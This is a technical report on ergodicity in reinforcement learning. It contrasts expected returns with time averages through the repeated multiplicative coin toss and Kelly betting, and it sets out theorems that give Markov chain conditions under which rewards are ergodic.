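# Ergodicity in Reinforcement Learning: Ensemble Averages, Time Averages and Ergodicity Transformations

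## Rewards, returns and the two kinds of average

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores in future. Most methods aim to maximise the total score averaged over many imagined repetitions of the task. A single agent that operates for a long time instead experiences the average over its own history. Ergodicity is the property that makes these two averages equal. When it doesn't hold, a way of behaving can have an excellent average across repetitions and still ruin nearly every agent that adopts it.

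### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. At each discrete time step, the robot is in some *state*, here its battery charge, which is either high or low. It picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the charge is low, go home and recharge. The environment, which is everything the agent (here, the robot) cannot change at will, then produces a new state and a *reward*, a number the agent receives at that step. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". A policy can also be random and give each action a probability.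 A *trajectory* is one run of the agent through its environment, including the rewards it collected.

The mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement for the description of the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

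The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory. After $T$ steps it is

$$R(T) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T ,$$

so the *increments* of the return, its changes from one step to the next, are simply the rewards. Because chance enters through the environment and sometimes through the policy, the same policy yields different returns on different runs. The standard objective is to find the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected return:

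$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the expected value when the agent follows $\pi$, which is the sum of all possible returns, each weighted by its probability. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected value of a cumulative sum of rewards. The choice of average is therefore part of what the field means by a goal.

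When a task ends, the textbook sends the agent into an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and which yields only zero rewards. Other tasks go on indefinitely, and then the plain sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the second reward by $\gamma$, the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless stream of rewards of 1 has a discounted return of 100. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two roles for the discount factor, keeping the return finite and favouring quick results. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a single reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after 15 steps but 0.84 after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

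Discounting changes the weight of each time step, but the objective still averages over possible trajectories, so this report's question about ensemble and time averages remains. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact relationship between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open research question. Below, "return" means the undiscounted sum of rewards.

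### Averaging down a column and along a row

Once the policy is fixed, the rewards form a *stochastic process*, a sequence of random quantities ordered in time. It helps to picture such a process as a table with one row for each trajectory and one column for each time step. Here is a corner of such a table for an agent that receives +1 or −1 at each step, with equal probability and independently of everything before:

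| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.33 |
| Trajectory 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Trajectory 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.67 |
| Trajectory 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Column average | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |

The *ensemble average* is taken down a column, over independent trajectories at a fixed time step. As the number of trajectories grows, it approaches the expected value at that step. The *time average* is taken along a row, over a single trajectory whose length goes to infinity. Both are noisy with only four rows and six columns, so we are interested in what they approach as the table grows.

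Two ideas from probability theory make that question precise. An event happens *with probability one*, or "almost surely", if the exceptions have total probability zero. For example, a fair coin tossed forever will almost surely land tails at some point, although it could in principle land heads every time. The *law of large numbers* guarantees that the average of independent draws from one distribution converges, with probability one, to that distribution's expected value, if that value is finite.

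Baumann and colleagues define an ergodic reward process as follows. Write $r_t^{(i)}$ for the reward at step $t$ of trajectory $i$. The process is ergodic in the strong sense if, for every time step $t$ and every trajectory $i$,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} r_\tau^{(i)}$$

with probability one. The left side is the ensemble average $\mathbb{E}[r_t]$ and the right side is the time average of trajectory $i$. The equation is more demanding than it looks. Its right side does not mention $t$, so all columns must have the same average. Its left side does not mention $i$, so all rows must have the same average too. And the two common values must coincide.

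Half of this is easy to satisfy. Suppose a single coin toss at the start determines every reward. The agent receives +1 at every step after heads, or −1 at every step after tails. Each column, taken alone, has the same distribution as in the earlier process, so it still averages 0, as in the table above. But every row now averages either +1 or −1.

The other half fails more often, usually for a harmless reason. Suppose the can-collecting robot follows the policy "search when high, recharge when low". Each search collects exactly 3 cans and drains the battery to low half the time, while recharging takes one step and earns nothing. If every robot starts with a high charge, the expected rewards at the first four steps are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, and they continue to oscillate around 2 as they converge to it. In the long run, a single robot spends two thirds of its steps searching, so it also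 averages 2 cans per step. The process fails the strong definition only because the expected rewards at the early steps differ from this long-run average.

For such cases Baumann and colleagues add a weaker notion, *asymptotic* ergodicity, in which the ensemble average has to match the time average only in the limit of late time steps:

$$\lim_{N,\,t\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} r_\tau^{(i)}$$

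with probability one. The robot passes. It would pass the strong test as well if it began with a high charge two times out of three, since it would then start in the balance it otherwise takes a while to reach. Which environments guarantee either form is a matter of the structure of the underlying chain of states, a topic for a later section.

The word "ergodic" comes from statistical physics. Ludwig Boltzmann proposed in 1868 that ensemble averages equal time averages, but he first used a form of the word in 1884, according to *How and why does statistical mechanics work* (2011). Koopman, von Neumann and Birkhoff began the modern mathematical theory in 1931 and 1932, according to *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics* (2026).

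Mathematicians often require more of an ergodic process than equal averages. This report uses the same narrower meaning as *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014), which much of the later work on the subject builds on. In that paper, a quantity has the "ergodic property" if its expected value stays constant in time and its average along one trajectory converges to that constant with probability one.

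### Ergodic rewards, non-ergodic return

"Is it ergodic?" is an incomplete question until one names the quantity. The independent rewards of +1 and −1 show why.

The rewards themselves are ergodic in the strong sense. Every column has expected value 0 because +1 and −1 are equally likely, and every row has time average 0 with probability one by the law of large numbers.

If the table holds returns instead of rewards, each cell contains the running sum so far, and each row is a simple random walk. Trajectory 3 becomes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, and trajectory 4 becomes 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2. The column averages are still 0, since gains and losses balance across trajectories, but the spread within a column grows over time. Each reward has variance 1, and variances of independent quantities add, so $R(T)$ has variance $T$. Its typical distance from zero is therefore about $\sqrt{T}$, or about 10 after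 100 steps, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million. Given enough time, a trajectory passes any given level, whether above or below zero.

The row averages of this second table do not converge. The average height of the walk over its first $T$ steps has a variance of roughly $T/3$, so it typically lies about 58 units from zero after 10,000 steps and about 577 after a million. The averages of different trajectories therefore spread further apart as $T$ grows. The return is non-ergodic, even though its increments are ergodic.

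Dividing the return by time reconciles the two results. The quantity $R(T)/T$ is the average reward so far, and its typical size is $\sqrt{T}/T = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at the three horizons above. The average reward therefore converges even though the return can move arbitrarily far from zero.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) discuss these same rewards, produced by an agent that hops at random between a +1 state and a −1 state. They conclude that the rewards fail the ergodicity condition because the return has unbounded variance. The return's variance is unbounded, but the condition concerns $R(T)/T$, whose variance is $1/T$ and vanishes as $T$ grows, so the rewards satisfy it. A theorem in the 2026 paper, which shares several authors with the 2023 paper, gives the correct result if the agent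 is equally likely to start in either state.

Peters and Gell-Mann consider a gambler whose wins and losses do not depend on current wealth. The gambler's wealth is not ergodic, but the change in wealth per round is. If the gamble is favourable, the expected value of wealth is also not constant, because it rises with every round.

The standard objective should be judged by whether the rewards are ergodic, not whether the return is. If the rewards are ergodic with common average $\rho$, the expected return over $T$ steps is $\rho T$, and each trajectory also accumulates reward at the rate $\rho$ in the long run. A single agent therefore does better over time under a policy with a higher expected return. This holds even if the return is non-ergodic, as almost any return that keeps growing is.

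### The mean and the typical trajectory

An expected value is a mean, so it need not resemble any actual outcome. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this in their 2023 paper with a self-driving car. Its policy could have a high average return if half its journeys were very fast and the other half ended in a crash, but a passenger taking one journey would have a 50% chance of crashing.

Two other summaries describe individual outcomes more closely. The *median* is the value that half the trajectories end above and half end below. The *typical* outcome, in a looser sense, is the range in which nearly all trajectories end up. For the +1 and −1 rewards, the distribution of returns is symmetric, so the mean and median are both 0, although only about 8% of trajectories have a return of exactly 0 after 100 steps. The mean and median can differ when the distribution is lopsided. If 99 trajectories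 out of 100 end with a return of 0 and one ends with 1,000, the median is 0, but the single large return raises the mean to 10.

A gap between the mean and the median does not by itself mean that ergodicity fails. Suppose that at each step, independently of the others, an agent receives a reward of 1,000 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. The mean reward at any one step is 10 and the median is 0. After 100 steps, 37% of trajectories still have nothing. But after 10,000 steps, nearly every trajectory has won between 80 and 120 times, for an average reward between 8 and 12 per step, and by the law of large numbers this average converges to 10 with probability 1. The median may still matter a great deal for an agent that runs for only a short time.

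When rewards are non-ergodic, differences between trajectories may not even out over time. If gains and losses compound, as in the repeated coin toss of Peters and Gell-Mann, the mean can grow without bound because of a few extraordinary trajectories, which become rarer the longer the game goes on.

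## The repeated coin toss: the mean grows while almost every player loses

A player starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin many times. Heads increases the player's current wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. All of the wealth is at stake on every toss, so gains and losses compound. In reinforcement learning terms, the reward is the change in wealth on one toss, and the return is the player's wealth, including the starting 100.

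Peters and Gell-Mann published the standard analysis of this game in the journal *Chaos* in 2016. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters also mentions a 2011 public talk on it. Peters used the game as the opening example in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), a broader critique of economic theory. Baumann and colleagues later brought the game into reinforcement learning.

### Up 5% on average, down 5% over time

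Whatever the player has before a toss, the expected wealth after it is $\tfrac12 \times 1.5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 1.05$ times as much. The tosses are independent, so these factors multiply, and the mean after $T$ tosses is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = 100 \times 1.05^{T}.$$

A single trajectory with $k$ heads ends at

$$R(T) = 100 \times 1.5^{k} \times 0.6^{\,T-k},$$

whatever the order of the heads and tails. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, a loss of 10% over two tosses. A player who has lost 40% needs a gain of 67% to get back to the starting point, and heads provides only 50%.

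In the long run, heads and tails come up equally often. To turn this into a growth rate, take the logarithm of wealth, which converts the product of factors into a sum, and divide by the number of tosses:

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{R(T)}{100} = \frac{k}{T}\ln 1.5 + \Big(1-\frac{k}{T}\Big)\ln 0.6 \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac12 \ln 0.9 \approx -0.0527 .$$

By the law of large numbers, $k/T$ converges to one half with probability one, so almost every trajectory has this time-average growth rate. It corresponds to a factor of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per toss, or a loss of about 5.1%. This factor is the geometric mean of 1.5 and 0.6, whereas the ensemble average grows by their arithmetic mean, 1.05. Euclid knew that the geometric mean is the smaller of the two, and Peters credits W. A. Whitworth with noting the connection to gambling in 1870.

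The rewards are therefore non-ergodic. The expected reward on toss $t$ is $5 \times 1.05^{t-1}$, which grows without limit. Along a single trajectory, wealth shrinks towards zero, so the total reward approaches −100 and the average reward per toss approaches zero. The process does not meet even the asymptotic version of the definition, because the expected reward does not converge.

The two averages already differ after a few tosses. The table lists every outcome for two and three tosses, with H for heads and T for tails. The last column is each row's wealth multiplied by its probability, so the entries add up to the mean.

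| Tosses | Sequences | Final wealth | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | HH | 225 | 1/4 | 56.25 |
| 2 | HT, TH | 90 | 1/2 | 45.00 |
| 2 | TT | 36 | 1/4 | 9.00 |
| 3 | HHH | 337.50 | 1/8 | 42.19 |
| 3 | HHT, HTH, THH | 135 | 3/8 | 50.63 |
| 3 | HTT, THT, TTH | 54 | 3/8 | 20.25 |
| 3 | TTT | 21.60 | 1/8 | 2.70 |

The means after two and three tosses are 110.25 and 115.76, as the formula predicts. After two tosses, only one sequence in four leaves the player ahead. Baumann and colleagues show this case in their 2026 paper and write that the 25% chance then shrinks exponentially. It does in the long run, but not steadily at first. After three tosses, half of the sequences leave the player ahead, because two heads out of three are enough.

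Over longer games the mean and the median move far apart:

| Tosses | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead | Chance of reaching the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% | 17% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | about 1 in 7,000 | about 1 in a trillion |

After 100 tosses, the median player has 50 heads. Nearly three quarters of players have between 45 and 55 heads and finish with wealth between about 0.005 and 50. Peters plots 150 simulated trajectories of 1,000 tosses each. There is about a 2% chance that any of 150 players finishes ahead after that many tosses.

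Peters and Gell-Mann use the game to rebut advice from a decision theory text by Chernoff and Moses, who recommended repeating any game with a favourable expected value many times, arguing that the player's money is eventually bound to increase. The advice is right when the stakes are fixed sums of money, but a player who follows it in this game is almost certain to lose nearly everything.

### Where the mean comes from

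A player is ahead after $T$ tosses if $1.5^k \times 0.6^{T-k}$ is greater than 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the share of heads gives

$$\frac{k}{T} > \frac{\ln(5/3)}{\ln(5/2)} \approx 0.5575 .$$

Göll and Hug (2021), in *On a game of chance in Marc Elsberg's thriller 'GREED'*, derive this threshold and find that a player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses, which has a probability of 13.6%. The required share of heads stays at 55.75% however long the game lasts, while the actual share tends to get closer to 50% as the number of tosses grows. In 1,000 tosses the player needs 558 heads, more than three and a half standard deviations above the expected 500.

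Trajectories that end only slightly ahead cannot account for a mean of 13,150. Replacing one tail with a head multiplies final wealth by $1.5/0.6 = 2.5$, but above 50% heads, each additional head also makes that number of heads less likely. Near 50% the probability falls slowly, so the contribution to the mean still grows. The contribution peaks where the two effects balance, which is when heads are 2.5 times as common as tails and make up 5/7, or about 71%, of the tosses.

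The same result follows from an exact identity that Göll and Hug use in a proof. The contribution of all trajectories with $k$ heads to the mean growth factor is

$$\binom{T}{k}\frac{1}{2^{T}}\,1.5^{k}\,0.6^{\,T-k} \;=\; 1.05^{T}\binom{T}{k}\Big(\frac57\Big)^{k}\Big(\frac27\Big)^{T-k},$$

where $\binom{T}{k}$ counts the sequences with $k$ heads. Apart from the factor $1.05^T$, the right side is the probability of $k$ heads from a biased coin that lands heads five times out of seven. The players toss a fair coin, but the mean is distributed over their trajectories as if the coin were biased.

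For a fair coin, the probability that a share $a$ of $T$ tosses lands heads falls roughly as $\exp(-T\,[\ln 2 + a\ln a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)])$. With $a = 5/7$, this is $\exp(-0.095\,T)$, while wealth on trajectories with that share of heads grows as $\exp(0.144\,T)$. Their product is $\exp(0.049\,T)$, or $1.05^T$. The mean grows by 5% a toss because these lucky trajectories gain wealth faster than they become rare.

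After 100 tosses, about half of the mean of 13,150 comes from players with at least 72 heads. Roughly one player in 160,000 gets that many, and a player with exactly 72 heads has about 293 million. The 86% of players who end with less than they started with contribute only about 4.5 to the mean.

Göll and Hug analyse a version of the game from a novel. A gambler puts up a stake and follows a score that starts at 100 and changes by the original game's rules for 100 tosses. If the final score is above 100, the gambler receives double the stake, however high the score. The novel does not specify what a loser gets, so Göll and Hug assume that a loser keeps a share of the stake proportional to the final score. The mean score still grows to 131.5 times its starting value, but the gambler loses 68% of the stake on average, because the fixed prize removes the rare, enormous payouts that made the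 original game favourable in expectation.

### Why simulations miss the mean

The same rare trajectories make the mean hard to estimate by simulation. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 players for 100 tosses, starting from $100. In the simulation, 86% of players lost money and median final wealth was $0.52, both close to the exact values. The sample mean was $22,303, about 70% above the true mean of $13,150. A single player with 72 heads would add about $29,000 to the average of 10,000 players, but most groups of that size contain no such player.

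A useful estimate needs enough runs to include some trajectories with about 71% heads. The probability of such a trajectory falls roughly as $\exp(-0.095\,T)$, so the number of runs must grow roughly as $\exp(0.095\,T)$, and doubling the length of the game roughly squares the number needed. By this measure, ten thousand runs are enough for about 97 tosses, a million for about 146 and a billion for about 218.

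This is a minimum for seeing the relevant trajectories at all, and a precise estimate takes many more runs. The variance of the sample mean over $N$ runs, divided by the square of the true mean, is $(1.184^T - 1)/N$. A standard error of 10% of the true mean therefore requires about 440 runs for 10 tosses and about 2 billion for 100.

*The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) studies the same problem in a continuous-time model of compounding growth. Peters and Adamou find that the average of $N$ trajectories follows the expected value only until about time $2\ln N/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the size of the random fluctuations. In one of their examples, the expected value grows at a rate of 0.05 and a single trajectory shrinks at the same rate, much as in the coin toss. An average over 256 trajectories follows the expected value for about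 55 units of time. After that, the largest trajectory begins to dominate the average, and for any finite $N$ the growth rate of the average eventually falls to that of a single trajectory.

Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page based on a 1990 tutorial by the physicist Sidney Redner, explains that the estimate improves unevenly as runs are added. With few runs, the most probable outcomes dominate. As the number grows, rare events begin to appear and the estimate fluctuates strongly. It converges only once the sample contains enough of these rare events.

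The mean can still describe how a player's wealth grows if that wealth is spread over many coins. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) contrasts the repeated game with many tosses played in parallel, where about half the coins land heads and the total stake grows by 5%. A player can also split all wealth equally among several independent coins and redivide the total equally after each round. With two coins, wealth shrinks by 0.2% a round in the long run. With three it grows by 1.6%, and the growth approaches 5% as the number of coins increases. Players who pool and share their wealth after each round get the same result. A lone player with one coin cannot, which is why Peters objects to using the expected value as a guide for an individual.

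### Staking only part of the wealth

So far the player has had to stake everything. Now let the player choose a bet fraction $F$ between 0 and 1 and keep the rest safe. Heads multiplies total wealth by $1 + 0.5F$ and tails by $1 - 0.4F$. The mean becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = 100\,(1 + 0.05F)^{T},$$

which increases with $F$. A player who wants the largest expected wealth should therefore stake everything on every toss. The time-average growth rate is

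$$g(F) = \tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F) + \tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F) = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1 + 0.1F - 0.2F^{2}\right).$$

The expression inside the last logarithm has the derivative $0.1 - 0.4F$, which is zero at $F = 0.25$, where $g = \tfrac12 \ln 1.0125 \approx 0.0062$, a gain of about 0.62% per toss. At $F = 0.5$ the terms $0.1F$ and $0.2F^2$ cancel and growth is zero. At any higher fraction it is negative.

| Bet fraction $F$ | Change in the mean per toss | Long-run change per toss on one trajectory | Median after 1,000 tosses | Chance of being ahead after 1,000 tosses |
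|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1.25% | +0.62% | about 49,800 | 96% |
| 0.5 | +2.5% | 0 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.75 | +3.75% | −1.9% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4% |
| 1 | +5% | −5.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.014% |

For small stakes, $g(F)$ is approximately $0.05F - 0.1F^2$. The gain from the favourable odds is proportional to the stake, but the loss from fluctuations grows with its square. With the same coin and payoffs, wealth therefore grows in the long run if the stake is small and shrinks toward zero if it is large.

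The value 0.25 is the *Kelly fraction* for this game. The method comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), a paper on communication theory. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives advance news of results over an unreliable wire and can still bet at even odds. The news is right with probability $q$ and wrong with probability $p = 1 - q$. Betting everything each time maximises expected capital, which grows by a factor of $2q$ per bet, but the first wrong message leaves the gambler with nothing. With $q = 0.6$, mean capital grows by 20% per bet, yet only 0.6% of gamblers have any money left after ten bets.

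Kelly instead let the gambler bet a fixed fraction $\ell$ of current capital and maximised the long-run growth rate

$$G = q\log(1+\ell) + p\log(1-\ell).$$

The maximum is at $\ell = q - p$, or 20% of capital when $q = 0.6$. Kelly showed that the highest growth rate, with logarithms to base 2, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's theory. In the coin toss, the player's advantage comes from unequal payoffs, but the calculation is the same. For a game that adds a fraction $b$ of the stake with probability $p_{\text{win}}$ and otherwise removes a fraction $a$, setting the derivative of the growth rate to zero gives

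$$F^{*} = \frac{p_{\text{win}}}{a} - \frac{1-p_{\text{win}}}{b},$$

provided the result lies between 0 and 1. Here it is $0.5/0.4 - 0.5/0.5 = 0.25$.

Kelly explains that the logarithm appears in this argument because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. It does not describe how much the gambler enjoys money. If the gambler could bet one dollar a week but never reinvest the winnings, the gains themselves would add up, and the gambler should maximise the expected gain on each bet.

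Kelly proved that in a game without end, a gambler who bets the optimal fraction will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction. For a game that stops after a given number of bets, Kelly accepted that the choice depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

### Heavy tails, high variance and bad odds

The coin toss combines several features that are easy to confuse with non-ergodicity. One is *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under the normal distribution. The abstract of the 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues uses this feature to introduce the problem, since rare extreme returns can dominate an expected value. But an ergodic process can also have heavy tails. Suppose each reward is independent and exceeds any value $x \geq 1$ with probability $x^{-1.5}$. Its variance is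 infinite, but its mean is 3, and the average along almost every trajectory converges to 3, though slowly. A process can also be non-ergodic without heavy tails. Examples are the random walk from the previous section and its continuous counterpart, Brownian motion, which *A recipe for irreproducible results* (2017) uses to illustrate broken ergodicity.

Non-ergodicity is also different from high variance. Multiplying the earlier rewards of +1 and −1 by a million would give them an enormous variance, but they would still be ergodic. A player who stakes 1% of wealth on each coin toss never gains or loses more than 0.5% at a time, but the rewards are still non-ergodic because their expected size grows with expected wealth. The non-ergodicity hardly matters in this case, because the mean grows by 0.050% a toss and a single trajectory by 0.049%.

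Whether a game is ergodic does not depend on whether its odds are favourable. A game that pays 1 with probability 40% and costs 1 with probability 60% is ergodic, and its expected loss of 0.2 a round is what every player will lose on average in the long run. The coin toss is non-ergodic and has favourable odds on each toss, yet it still ruins players who stake everything. If tails removed 10% instead of 40%, the game would remain non-ergodic, but both the mean and a single trajectory would grow, by 20% and about 16% a toss respectively.

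Fixing the stakes in dollars removes the problem, even though the first toss stays the same. Collins simulated 10,000 players who started with $100 and won $50 or lost $40 on each of 100 tosses, whatever their current wealth. The expected reward and the time average are both $5 a toss. At the end, the mean wealth was $602, the median was $600, and 87% of players were ahead. Even so, more than half had fallen to zero or below at some point. If the game had stopped for players who ran out of money, many of these trajectories would have ended there, and the time average of $5 would not have described them.

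## Which reward processes are ergodic

The coin toss is non-ergodic when the stake is a share of wealth and ergodic when it is a fixed sum. Both results came from calculating the two averages directly, but few environments are simple enough for that. In many others, we can tell whether the reward process is ergodic from which states lead to which and whether the agent can return to a state after leaving it.

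### Ergodic decision processes

"Ergodic" already had a meaning in reinforcement learning that concerns states rather than rewards. Under a fixed policy, the states an agent visits form a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. In course slides, Machado describes an MDP as ergodic if the starting state and the agent's early decisions have only a temporary effect, so that the long-run probability of being in a given state depends only on the policy and the transition probabilities.

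A Markov chain is *irreducible* if every state eventually leads to every other with positive probability. It is *periodic* if it can return to a state only at multiples of some number of steps greater than one, such as every second step, and otherwise *aperiodic*. A *recurrent class* is a group of states that all lead to one another and that the chain never leaves once inside. In a finite chain, all other states are *transient*, meaning the chain eventually leaves them for good.

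Papers combine these terms differently, so calling an MDP ergodic is ambiguous without a definition. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) calls an MDP ergodic only if every stationary policy produces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Baumann et al. (2026) quote a looser definition from a textbook by Martin Puterman, which requires the states to form a single recurrent class under every deterministic policy. This allows periodic chains but no transient states. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) uses *unichain* for a still weaker property, in which every deterministic policy produces a single recurrent class and possibly some transient states.

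These definitions apply to every policy and don't involve rewards, whereas reward ergodicity concerns the rewards that one policy produces. The 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues illustrates the difference with an agent that never leaves its starting state and receives +1 at every step. If there are several possible starting states, the MDP is non-ergodic by any definition, but the rewards are ergodic in the strong sense because every reward is 1. If one state instead gives a reward of 1 and another gives 3, and the agent is equally likely to start in either, the chain is the same but the rewards are non-ergodic, because half the trajectories average 1 and the other half average 3.

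### Two theorems for finite chains

In their 2026 paper, Baumann and colleagues prove two theorems that give conditions on the Markov chain under which the rewards are ergodic. Both assume a finite number of states and actions, transition probabilities that stay the same over time, and a bounded reward that depends only on the current transition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since an agent that always earns +1 has ergodic rewards even if its chain doesn't meet them.

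By the first theorem, the rewards are ergodic in the strong sense if the chain is irreducible and aperiodic and the starting state follows the *stationary distribution*. This is a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same after one step of the chain.

The proof deals with columns and rows separately. The columns are easy. The state has the same distribution at every step, so the expected reward is also the same at every step. With $\pi(s)$ for the stationary probability of state $s$, $P(s,s')$ for the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and $g(s,s')$ for the reward on that move, it equals

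$$\rho = \sum_{s,s'} \pi(s)\,P(s,s')\,g(s,s').$$

The ordinary law of large numbers is not enough for the rows, because successive states are not independent. Baumann and colleagues cite a version of the law for Markov chains. One standard way to prove it is to cut the trajectory into independent pieces.

For example, the can-collecting robot collects 3 cans on each search. Half of its searches drain the battery, and it then needs one step to recharge. We can split its trajectory into pieces that each begin when the charge is high. Half of the pieces last one step, a search that leaves the charge high, and the other half last two, a search and a recharge. Each piece yields 3 cans, and the lengths of the pieces are independent. By the law of large numbers, the average length converges to 1.5 steps, so almost every trajectory averages $3/1.5 = 2$ cans per step. The column average is also 2,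 because under the stationary distribution the charge is high two thirds of the time, and the robot collects 3 cans on each of those steps.

This argument does not require aperiodicity. The lecture notes *Ergodicity* describe a chain that alternates between states A and B. Suppose the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. If the chain is equally likely to start in either state, every column and every row averages one half, and the rewards are ergodic in the strong sense. If it always starts in A, the column averages alternate between 1 and 0 without converging, so the rewards do not meet even the asymptotic definition.

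The second theorem therefore requires aperiodicity, but it drops the condition on how the chain starts. If the chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class, with or without transient states, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic. The proof works because the distribution over states approaches the stationary distribution exponentially fast from any starting point.

*Ergodic Theory of Markov and Related Processes* (2007), an online notebook entry, explains why for the irreducible case. In general, one can write the starting distribution as the stationary distribution plus a few correction terms. Each step of the chain multiplies each correction by a fixed number smaller than 1 in absolute value. The robot's chain has only one correction, and its multiplier is $-\tfrac12$, so when the robot starts with a high charge, its expected rewards of 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875 differ from 2 by 1,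 −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. By the eleventh step the difference is below 0.001. Along a row, the chain spends only finitely many steps in transient states, so their share of a long average shrinks to zero.

Baumann and colleagues consider the aperiodicity condition mild, since a single action that might leave the state unchanged is usually enough to break the cycle. A cycle that persists does little harm. For example, if all the robots earn more on weekdays than at weekends, their column averages never settle, but their long-run averages still agree with one another.

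If rewards are bounded and almost every trajectory has the same time average $\rho$, the expected average reward also approaches $\rho$ as the run gets longer. Over a long run, only a small fraction of trajectories can still have an average far from $\rho$, and with bounded rewards they can shift the mean only slightly. A lasting gap between the mean and the typical trajectory therefore requires either trajectories with different long-run time averages or unbounded rewards, as in the coin toss.

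### A mistaken counterexample

The agent that hops at random between a +1 state and a −1 state has ergodic rewards, as these theorems imply for an ergodic MDP. The 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues contradicts the theorems by calling these rewards non-ergodic because the variance of the return is unbounded. As explained earlier, though, the equality of averages concerns $R(T)/T$, and the rewards satisfy it.

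The theorems give the same result. Each state can lead to itself and to the other, so the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, and its stationary distribution gives each state probability one half. If the agent's starting state is drawn from this distribution, its rewards are ergodic in the strong sense. If the agent always starts in the +1 state and collects that reward first, only the first reward has a different distribution from the rest, so the rewards are asymptotically ergodic.

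The variance argument also conflicts with the rest of the 2023 paper. The paper's method is to find a transformation of the return whose increments consist of a constant drift plus independent noise. The variance of the sum of these increments grows in proportion to time, as it does for the return of the +1 and −1 agent. If this growth ruled out ergodicity, the transformed returns wouldn't be ergodic either. The conflict doesn't affect the paper's analysis of the coin toss, which doesn't depend on the +1 and −1 example.

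### Rewards that depend on the accumulated return

In the coin toss, the reward is a share of current wealth, so it depends on every earlier toss. The theorems do not cover this case if the reward must be determined by a state that excludes wealth. Baumann and colleagues (2026) conclude that rewards that depend on earlier rewards are generally non-ergodic.

Adding wealth to the state makes the process Markov again, because the next wealth then depends only on the current wealth and the next toss. But the process still doesn't settle into a stationary distribution. For a player who stakes everything, the standard deviation of wealth grows from about 340 after 10 tosses to about 60 million after 100.

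There isn't even a recurrent class for the player to settle into. After $k$ heads and $m$ tails, wealth has changed by a factor of

$$1.5^{k}\times 0.6^{m} = \frac{3^{\,k+m}}{2^{k}\,5^{m}},$$

which is never exactly 1 after the first toss, because no power of 3 is divisible by 2 or 5. The player never has the same wealth twice. Every state is transient, the number of states is infinite, and the rewards have no upper bound, so the assumptions of both theorems fail.

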